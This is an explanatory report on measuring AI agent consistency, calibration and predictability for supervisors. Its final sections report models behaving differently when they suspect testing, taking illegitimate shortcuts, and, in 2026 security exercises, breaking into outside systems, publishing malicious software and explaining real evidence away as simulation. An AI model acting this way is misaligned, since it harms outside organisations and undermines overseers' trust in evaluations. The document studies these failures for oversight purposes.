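Most of the leading models lost little on the airline tasks, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. The researchers think the structure of the airline tasks limits the losses. An agent can change a booking in only a few valid ways, so it still takes one of them when it slightly misreads a request. On the open web, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to a different search, and its later steps build on whatever that search finds.

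A ratio of averages can miss much of an agent's inconsistency. If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks in their original wording and a different set of 80 when they are reworded, the ratio of its two success rates is 1, even though the result may have changed on as many as 40 tasks. To find out whether an agent will handle a particular customer's phrasing, a company would have to compare results task by task.

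### Repeated mistakes and scattered ones

Outcome consistency treats reliable success and reliable failure alike. A supervisor may want to know specifically about the failures: when the agent gets something wrong, would it make the same mistake on another run? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure this, in research for a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They divide a model's error into two parts:

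Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time.

The paper's main results use a measure based on cross-entropy, but a version based on the Brier score gives similar results and is easier to work through. Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of an answer is the sum of its squared differences from the correct answer, which is 0 if the answer is right and 2 if it is wrong.

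A model that always answers B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0). Its error is 2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.

Another model answers A half the time, B a quarter of the time and C a quarter of the time. Its error is 0 on half the runs and 2 on the others, so it averages 1. Its average answer is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), which gives

Bias² = 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375

Variance = 1 − 0.375 = 0.625

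and an error-incoherence of 0.625.

When there are only two possible results, such as pass and fail, error-incoherence is the chance that a system will succeed if it retries the task from a randomly chosen failed run. This helps a supervisor decide whether to tell an agent to try again. This definition also makes the measure depend heavily on how often the system succeeds, as these four imaginary agents show.

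| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence | Best possible Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeds 50% of the time on every task | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Succeeds 10% of the time on every task | 10 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The agent in the top row has the highest error-incoherence, yet its results are much easier to predict than those of the agent that succeeds half the time. A supervisor can better judge how surprising an agent will be from the last column, or from consistency and accuracy together.

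### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software bugs to fix, and questions about how a model would respond to events such as being shut down. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. A check with 100 answers per question suggested that 30 were enough for a stable average over a whole benchmark, but not for a single question.

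On the multiple-choice questions, the 30 answers came from prompts with ten sets of worked examples, three answers from each. Part of the measured variation therefore comes from changes in the prompt. The Princeton experiment, by contrast, kept rewording separate from repetition.

The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took when fixing bugs. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers controlled for difficulty by splitting the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as those with less, but their errors were considerably more scattered.

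This pattern doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. For many questions, a short argument may lead to only one or two plausible answers, while a long one could end almost anywhere. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and would appear whichever model answered them. The paper also has some evidence against a causal effect. When the researchers made models reason for longer by setting a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may just be a sign that the model hasn't found a clear way to reach an answer.

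Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a higher failure rate doesn't automatically raise it. A model that failed a hard task in the same way every time would have an error-incoherence of zero. This undercuts some critics' objection that the finding is trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and so more variance.

Model size had mixed effects on consistency. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Gemma 3 followed a similar pattern on general knowledge questions, but Llama 3 did not. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained very small models, of up to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster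 than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several answers reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. With groups of size E, variance fell to about 1/E of its original value and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. For the model above that is right half the time, averaging five answers would cut variance from 0.625 to 0.125, error from 1 to 0.5, and error-incoherence from 0.625 to 0.25. Averaging more answers could not bring the error below 0.375, the part due to bias.

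Averaging several runs works for answers but much less well for actions. If three runs of the database agent merge two customer records and two runs delete them, there is no average action to carry out. The company could run the agent five times on copies of the database and compare the results before changing the real one, but it can't do that with an email the agent has already sent.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

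Hägele and colleagues argued from these results that if errors on long, difficult tasks are mostly variance, future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. People who worry about advanced AI often imagine instead a system that pursues the wrong goal with great skill. Such a system would fail consistently, so its error would be mostly bias.

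Critics objected to the word "incoherence", which the paper originally used on its own. In ordinary speech, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself. By the paper's definition, a program that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while an agent that fails one run in a thousand on every task has an incoherence of 0.999. A poker player who uses the best strategy, varying their play so that opponents can't read them, would also seem incoherent.

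Hägele and colleagues accepted much of this criticism and agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, since it could also refer to how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single run are consistent with each other. Their revised post uses "error incoherence", defines it as a share of the error, and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. The revised paper also changes the term in most places, but its abstract still emphasises that larger models are more incoherent in several settings.

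Critics argued that the experiments provide very little evidence about the goals of much more capable systems, because a small model that misses a target through lack of ability is not pursuing a wrong goal, even though both count as bias. The researchers stood by the implications they had drawn. They replied that trends measured in small systems have often held for large ones, and that they trust such trends more than thought experiments. They added that a system with a hidden goal would fit their framework, since it would consistently bring about a result that nobody intended.

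That last reply holds only if the tests include a situation where the system acts on its goal. A system that behaved well throughout testing would have no error to divide up. The measure also needs a way to check each answer, such as an answer key or software tests, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals. The results look sound as a description of how these models failed on these benchmarks, but they are weak evidence about what goals a far more capable system would have.

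The distinction between bias and variance is useful for everyday supervision, whatever one thinks of that argument. Rerunning a task exposes mistakes that vary from run to run but not a mistake the model makes every time, so someone who reruns a task to check it may take five identical wrong answers as confirmation.

### People who judge the same case twice

People are inconsistent too, often more than they realise. In a noise audit, many of an organisation's professionals independently judge the same cases, and the organisation measures how much their judgements differ. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an audit at an insurance company. Executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same customer to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent, as when one underwriter sets a premium of 9,500 dollars and another sets one of 16,700.

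This figure mostly reflects differences between people, and replacing the whole team with a single model would remove them. Any mistake the model made consistently would then affect every customer, whereas previously a second underwriter might have noticed it.

Asking one person to judge the same case again is the closer parallel to running a model twice. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) did this in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, giving each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that they had compared about seven months earlier. Examiners repeated their decision 90 per cent of the time when the prints came from the same finger and 86 per cent of the time when they came from different fingers. They were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult. Examiners who had wrongly ruled out a match did so again only 30 per cent of the time,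 and none of the four false matches recurred.

So these experts' mistakes were mostly scattered, and their rate of agreement with themselves falls within the AI agents' range of 72 to 92 per cent. This similarity means little by itself, because the tasks were very different (comparing fingerprints and rebooking flights, for example), and examiners could choose between a match, an exclusion and no conclusion, whereas the agents' runs could only succeed or fail. Neither the Princeton study nor *The Hot Mess of AI* asked people to repeat the tasks the models did, so there is no direct evidence about whether people or models are more consistent.

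A human benchmark would be slow to collect, because people have to forget a case before they can be retested on it, and they may have become better at the job by then. A model can attempt the same task five times in an afternoon without remembering the earlier attempts. The company with the customer database could mix 50 old cases into its employees' ordinary work several months after they first handled them, and run the agent on the same cases.

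Outcome consistency scores are comparable only when they are based on the same number of runs. Suppose an employee and an AI agent both have an 80 per cent chance of handling each case correctly. The employee's expected outcome consistency is 0.68 with two attempts per case, while the agent's is 0.49 with five. The employee would appear far more consistent, although the two are equally consistent. Counting how often a pair of attempts at the same case has the same result avoids this problem, because the expected figure is 68 per cent for both.

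## Forecasting failure from the system's own confidence

Running a task again costs as much as the first attempt and won't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. A supervisor can use forecasts instead. The simplest way to get them is to ask the agent for the percentage chance that each job has gone well, then have an employee check the jobs with the lowest percentages. The supervisor can also train a second model on the agent's past successes and failures. Neither method requires the supervisor to understand the agent, but the supervisor does need to know how accurate the forecasts are.

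### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Confidence calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. If an agent gives a confidence of 80 per cent on many jobs, about 80 per cent of them should succeed. To measure this, researchers sort the runs into bins of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

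Here N is the number of runs, n_b is the number of runs in bin b, ȳ_b is the share of those runs that succeeded, and c̄_b is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated agent scores 0.

Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It compares every successful run with every failed one:

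AUROC = (pairs where the success had higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A score of 1 means that every success had higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score depends on both properties. With c for the confidence in each run and y for its result (1 or 0), it is

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Suppose an agent reports 80 per cent confidence on each of ten tasks and succeeds on eight. All ten runs fall in one bin, where confidence and success rate are both 0.8, so its calibration error is 0. All 16 pairs of one success and one failure are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16. Despite the agent's perfect calibration, a supervisor with time to check two runs would have to pick them at random, and would usually miss both failures.

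A second agent also succeeds on eight tasks out of ten. It reports 60 per cent confidence on the eight successes and 50 per cent on the two failures. Its calibration error is very poor, at 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42, but its AUROC is 1, so a supervisor who checks the two runs with the lowest confidence will find both failures. Its Brier score is 0.178, slightly worse than the first agent's.

A standard formula explains this odd result by splitting the Brier score into parts:

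Brier = M − R + s(1 − s)

M is miscalibration, the average squared gap between confidence and the success rate at that confidence level. R is resolution, which measures how far the success rates at different confidence levels differ from the overall rate, s. For the first agent, M and R are both 0, and the remaining 0.16 is the uncertainty left when only the overall rate is known. For the second, R is 0.16, which cancels that uncertainty, so the whole score of 0.178 comes from miscalibration. Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor resolution. Once staff have seen enough of the second agent's runs, they can read "60 per cent" as success and "50 per cent" as failure. They can't separate the first agent's good runs from its bad ones this way, because it gives both the same number.

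Real agents fall between these two. Suppose 100 runs in 1,000 fail, and staff can check the 200 with the lowest confidence. Checking 200 runs at random would find 20 failures on average. If the confidence scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, staff would find about 30 of the failures with an AUROC of 0.6, about 42 with 0.7, and about 66 with 0.85.

### Confidence after the task is finished

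Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration, discrimination and Brier scores in their test of 15 agents. They group these measures under predictability, although no person in the study had to predict what an agent would do. They asked each agent how confident it was after it had finished a task. The answers could help a supervisor choose which finished tasks to check, but they would come too late to stop an action such as a refund.

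Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, the airline customer service test, but not on GAIA, the test of web research and reasoning, where it got worse in some of the newest models. A newer agent's confidence on GAIA may therefore be closer to its success rate on average but no more useful for finding wrong answers.

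The τ-bench improvement depends on few failures, since an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of the 26 tasks fails on only about five. The choice of tasks also mattered, because calibration improved markedly when the researchers left out the 24 airline tasks with known errors. An agent looks overconfident if it solves a task but is marked wrong because the answer key is incorrect.

The study's overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, and it can rise without any improvement in self-assessment. An agent that always gives its true average success rate as its confidence would score 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, though its confidence doesn't separate successes from failures in either case. AUROC comparisons also need care because the paper's formula gives no credit for ties, so an agent with constant confidence would score 0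 instead of the usual 0.5.

### Forecasts before and during a run

A forecast is more useful if it arrives while the supervisor can still act on it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from three models, now about a year old, at several stages of 100 difficult programming tasks. For each forecast, a fresh copy of the model looked at the code and estimated the chance of success. Copies asked before the run saw only the task and the existing code, while those asked afterwards also saw the finished change. They could read files but not run tests, although a real reviewer would probably run them.

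| Model | Actual success (%) | Average forecast after the run (%) | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and their forecasts barely separated successes from failures. Each model's forecasts were slightly better before the run than after it, even though it had more information afterward. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the model from how hard the task is. That may be right, but with 100 tasks the differences between the before and after forecasts are well within the margin of error.

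Confidence usually fell during the run. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters. But it fell by 46 points on runs that succeeded and by 38 on runs that failed, so stopping every run with falling confidence would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that several leading models instead grew more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference, since Kaddour and colleagues told the model to look for signs of confusion.

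Telling the reviewing model to find bugs made its forecasts less extreme. An ordinary review gave one change to a library catalogue an 85 per cent chance of success. The bug hunt gave it 25 per cent, having found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and the change did fail. With GPT, however, the bug hunt lowered forecasts by about the same amount whether the change succeeded or failed. It reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but correcting the original percentages against past results reduced it to 0.01. The bug hunt may have added real information for the other two models, though the evidence is weak. It also cost more than twice as much as an ordinary review.

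A second prediction from another company's model would not have helped much. Before the run, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure) on 87 per cent of the tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

Newer models' confidence was a better guide to whether their forecasts were right in a test on household tasks. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models, which controlled a simulated person in 100 tasks, from waving to finding a mop, cleaning a stain and then sitting down. In about half the runs the simulator interfered, for example by making the person drop something. The models repeatedly forecast which parts of the task they would complete, and gave their confidence that the forecast was exactly right. They were overconfident too, but their confidence distinguished correct forecasts from incorrect ones with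 an AUROC of 0.72–0.87 before the run, 0.72–0.81 during it, and 0.69–0.86 in a final review.

Part of this advantage probably comes from the mix of tasks. AUROC compares every success with every failure, so a model can score well by being more confident about waving than about a long cleaning job. The programming tasks were all hard, which left fewer easy distinctions to make.

The models were worse at noticing what had just happened. DeepSeek's model correctly reported progress when it picked up a mop, but reported no change when the simulator then made it drop the mop. It was 99 per cent confident in both reports. All eight models raised their confidence in the final result after reporting progress, even when there had been none.

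Yang and colleagues then adjusted the percentages to fit past results, and calibration improved for every model and every type of report. For Gemini's reports on whether the last step had made progress, the adjustment put all the confidence scores in a single bin, so they closely resembled those of the agent that always gives 80 per cent. The calibration error fell to 0.03 per cent, although the original scores had an AUROC of only 0.53.

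### Asking about effort instead

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on questions from 38 tasks. After answering, the models rated several things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the question took and their ability to answer it. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Effort worked best for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best for recalling facts. Using the best single rating for each model raised AUROC by about 7 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone.

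These gains are somewhat inflated, because picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results will nearly always beat choosing one in advance. A company could avoid this by choosing the rating on one set of tasks and testing it on another. It shouldn't simply average all the ratings, because that made predictions worse than using confidence alone.

The ratings in that study were of answers the model had just given. Asking a model to rate its ability at a whole type of task seems to work less well. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found such ratings comparatively unreliable, although the models' estimates for individual cases still helped somewhat in deciding which cases to leave to someone else.

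### Reading success from a model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can record them after the model has read a question but before it writes anything, and train a probe, a small separate program, to predict whether the answer will be right. A linear probe is about as simple as such a program can be:

p̂ = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from questions the model got right and wrong, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

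Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on several small open models to predict, before a model answered, whether it would succeed. On mathematics, a linear probe for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly. With the most reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 87 to 92 per cent, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76 but was worse than the linear one at predicting the model's exact success rate. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to recover from a bad start or to go wrong, and a probe reading taken beforehand can't reflect these later changes.

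The probes picked up some information that was also present in the wording of the question. On programming problems, the probe for one small model scored 0.91, but a program based only on which words the question contained scored 0.86. For another model, the word-based program did slightly better than the probe.

The probes predicted how hard a problem is for people more accurately than how often the model would solve it. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer reasoning for problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them easily, so long reasoning is a poor predictor of failure. The probes still predicted the model's failures better than how hard people find the problems did.

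A probe can predict failure better after the model has answered. For one model in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), a probe's AUROC on mathematics questions rose from 0.72 at the end of the question to 0.95 at the end of the answer. By then the company has paid for the answer, but it can still decide not to use it.

### Assessors

An assessor is a separate model that predicts how well another system will do on a particular task. The idea comes largely from José Hernández-Orallo's research group in Valencia and its collaborators. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that an assessor can make its forecast before the system runs, and can forecast things other than success, such as whether an output will break a safety rule. A persuasive wrong answer can't mislead an assessor that never sees the output.

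*PredictaBoard* tested simple assessors on 41 language models, the best of which was a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each assessor converted a question's text into numbers and learned from thousands of marked answers which questions the model tended to get wrong. Most assessors performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. They had no access to the models' activations, so their results are a low baseline. The paper also cites more encouraging work by Schellaert and colleagues, whose assessors predicted performance better than the models' own confidence did on more than 100 tasks.

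*PredictaBoard* also measures how many questions a company could let a model answer while keeping errors under a set limit. With a limit of 10 per cent, the company could accept eight of the ten runs from the agent that gives 60 or 50 per cent, and none from the agent that always gives 80. The best pairs of model and assessor did well with a limit of 20 per cent, which isn't surprising because the best model was right 75 per cent of the time overall. The share of acceptable questions fell sharply at 10 per cent and was close to zero below 5 per cent.

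What an assessor learns reflects both the system and the mix of tasks the system was given. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that the weights in a simple assessor depend on which tasks the system attempted, although the system's abilities do not. If most of last year's long customer questions were about disputed refunds, which the model handled badly, an assessor may learn to predict failure on long questions. It will then raise false alarms when customers start writing long questions about easy topics.

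### Difficulty ratings from experts and from models

People who know a subject can sometimes forecast a model's failures better than the model can. *SciPredict* contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Fifteen models answered between 14 and 26 per cent correctly, and human experts about 20 per cent. The models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence, the question's difficulty and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment.

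The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the questions they considered least feasible to about 80 per cent on the most feasible. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time whatever rating they gave. But the models did better on questions that the experts rated as easier or more feasible.

This seems to conflict with the finding that probes predict failures better than human difficulty does, but *SciPredict* didn't test probes, and its experts were judging something different. They judged whether anyone could work out an experiment's result from the information provided, which depends partly on the question itself and limits people and models alike. A school mathematics problem always contains enough information, so how hard students find it depends more on the students. Expert ratings are also expensive. Three quarters of these experts had doctorates, and *SciPredict*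 matched them to questions in their own field.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems and separately asked them to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. The models answered 67 per cent correctly in the quarter of cases they rated easiest, 68 per cent in the next quarter, 59 per cent in the third and 38 per cent in the last. They could identify many of the hardest problems, but within the half they rated easier, their ratings did not predict accuracy. The pooled correlation may slightly understate how well individual models judge difficulty, because some may give higher ratings than others across all problems.

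Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, yet the models rated these versions slightly easier, by 0.18 points on average (p = 0.071, so this could be chance). Accuracy fell most on the problems they had originally rated easiest, from 67 to 49 per cent. It fell from 38 to 32 per cent on those rated hardest, partly because the models had already been failing many of them. A supervisor who checked only the problems a model rated as hard would have missed many of the new errors.

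### Using a forecaster on new kinds of task

| Forecaster | What it needs | When it is available | Weakness on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own confidence or ratings | A prompt, and past results to correct the numbers | Before, during or after the run | The old correction may no longer fit |
| A second copy told to find bugs | Access to the work, and money for a longer review | After the run | It may not recognise an unfamiliar flaw |
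| Activation probe | Access to the model's internals, and marked answers from that model | Before or after the answer | What it learned may not carry over |
| Assessor | Many marked results from the same system | Before the run | It may rely on patterns from the old mix of tasks |
| Expert ratings | An expert's time for each task | Before the run | Experts may not know what is hard for the model |

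Researchers have tested some of these weaknesses directly. In *PredictaBoard*, the share of questions a company could safely accept fell when assessors trained on one benchmark were used on another. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that its probes generalised poorly to questions requiring mathematical reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics would work on programming.

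A company can run a similar test on its own records by leaving every question about one topic, such as foreign currencies, out of training and then measuring how well the forecaster picks out the failures among them. Splitting last year's questions at random would put currency questions in both the training set and the test set, so it wouldn't test the forecaster on a new topic. If AUROC drops from 0.75 to 0.55 on the omitted topic, staff should expect a similar drop when customers begin asking about a new product. They would have to check every answer about that product at first, and at a failure rate of 10 per cent they would need to check about 200 answers to find 20 failures to learn from.

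## Predicting behaviour in conditions that were not tested

Staff can leave currency questions out of a forecaster's training because they know such questions exist, so they can't use this method for a change that nobody has thought of. An agent may have tidied 1,000 customer databases without trouble, but if all of them had working backups, its record doesn't show what it would do when a backup has failed. More runs with working backups would not help, because two agents with the same record in familiar conditions may behave differently in new ones.

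### Several explanations for one record

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer from an agent's past choices. They assume that the agent has a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and makes the decision that is best according to that model. The observer sees the choices and their results but not the model.

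The paper's simplest example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Whether a patient recovers also depends on blood pressure, which is good in 40 per cent of patients. The table shows the outcomes per 100 patients on each treatment.

| | Good blood pressure, recovered | Good blood pressure, still ill | Poor blood pressure, recovered | Poor blood pressure, still ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
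| Treatment 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Treatment 1 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Treatment 1 works better, with 60 recoveries to 40, so the AI prefers it. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The records don't show which treatment is better in that case, because 60 of the recorded patients were never observed with good blood pressure. Everyone who had good blood pressure without the drug recovered on treatment 1 and only half did on treatment 0, which suggests that treatment 1 is still better. But those people may also be fitter, and the AI's model may predict that the other 60 patients won't respond as they did, even with the drug.

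With the drug, the AI's model might therefore predict anything from 40 to 100 recoveries on treatment 1, and anything from 20 to 80 on treatment 0. If Δ is the predicted recovery rate on treatment 1 minus the rate on treatment 0, then

0.4 − 0.8 ≤ Δ ≤ 1.0 − 0.2

or −0.4 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.8. The AI will choose treatment 1 if Δ is positive and treatment 0 if it is negative, and the observer can't tell which. Bellot and colleagues write out two world models that both reproduce the table exactly. In one, 80 of 100 patients on the drug would recover with treatment 1 and 20 with treatment 0. In the other, the figures are 40 and 80.

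An agent is weakly predictable after a change if an observer can rule out at least one decision, because every world model that fits the record rates some alternative higher. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. If the agent is choosing between only two treatments, the two are equivalent. With ten treatments, an observer might be able to rule out only the most dangerous one, which could be enough for a supervisor.

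The medical AI isn't even weakly predictable, but it would be if the record covered more of the conditions it was about to face. Suppose 90 per cent of the original patients had good blood pressure, and as before all of them recovered on treatment 1 and half on treatment 0. The AI's model would then have to predict between 90 and 100 recoveries on treatment 1 and between 45 and 55 on treatment 0, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. Seeing the agent in several different environments also narrows the range. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, not how, Δ can be anything from −1 to 1, and no record, however long, rules out any decision.

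These results depend on generous assumptions. They assume that the AI has learned the true effects of its decisions in the familiar setting, always picks the best decision according to its own model, and pursues the same result that the observer measures. They also assume that the observer has data on every decision, including those the AI rarely takes. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's beliefs about the familiar setting to be slightly wrong, the range widened to between −0.55 and 0.88. The range was also wider, from −0.64 to 0.82, for an AI that pursued something closely related to recovery rather than recovery itself.

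In another way, the analysis is too pessimistic because it counts every world model that fits the record, however far-fetched, without estimating how likely each one is. A doctor who thinks the AI probably treats drug-controlled blood pressure like any other could reasonably expect treatment 1. But that expectation depends on a guess about the AI's world model that the record can't confirm.

### When the test is one of the conditions

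If a system can detect that it is being tested and its choices depend on this, a record made up entirely of tests does not show how it behaves in ordinary use. Predicting that behaviour from the record would be like predicting the medical AI's choices for patients with good blood pressure after seeing only its choices for patients with poor blood pressure.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96 per cent of runs. This figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings AISI published in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese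 AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

The 96 per cent figure is the share of runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was in a test. It doesn't show that the model concluded it was in one, or that it acted differently as a result. The figure also has to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 raised the same possibility in 95 per cent of real jobs, this would hardly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and its behaviour in the tests might be representative of its behaviour in real jobs.

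Anthropic tried to measure whether test awareness affected the model's choices. For the system card, the safety report it published with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from simulated situations. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, and three earlier models did so in 32 to 36 per cent. (AISI was counting something else in a different test, so nobody should read much into the difference between 43 and 96.)

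In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The omission is serious for forecasting, because test results overstate how well a model will behave when it is unaware of being tested if awareness makes it more careful, and understate it if awareness makes it careless.

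A model's behaviour can change when it has reason to think it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into an illegitimate shortcut. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by announcing a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took a couple of days and used the change to the prompt that had looked most telling in earlier tests, so a typical hint may matter less. In an earlier talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) also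 reported that removing test awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour.

By contrast, OpenAI's researchers found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than when making similar decisions in real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). The tests were long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to respond properly. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate a good deal. Telling it the correct purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction from telling it an incorrect one.

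This may explain part of the result for Fable 5.2, since the added sentence revealed the benchmark's purpose as well as its existence. It also means a supervisor can't apply a standard correction to test results, because the size and direction of the correction needed seem to depend on the model and on what it takes the test to be about.

### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

A model can also do harm by treating the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

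Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation, but later decided that it had relied too heavily on the model's own account. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown the evidence from the run one piece at a time, they judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence at about 1 per cent of its actions.

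Anthropic's researchers then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the network was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet reliably stopped the model from taking its original route. A supervisor reading the model's reasoning could not have predicted what it would do from what it said about its surroundings.

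The timing of an instruction also mattered. A reminder to keep to the systems named in the task worked 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but 40 per cent of the time when it came three turns earlier. Someone who had tested only the first arrangement would have greatly overestimated how often the model would obey the earlier reminder.

Before the incidents, Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behaviour in tests. Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices in a business exercise after describing the practice as unethical, and an earlier Mythos model had searched for users' credentials. From these, an observer could have forecast that a Claude model would sometimes explain away an awkward fact or overstep the limits of its task to finish it. But they could not have forecast how far it would go, because no earlier security exercise had combined mixed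 signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution.

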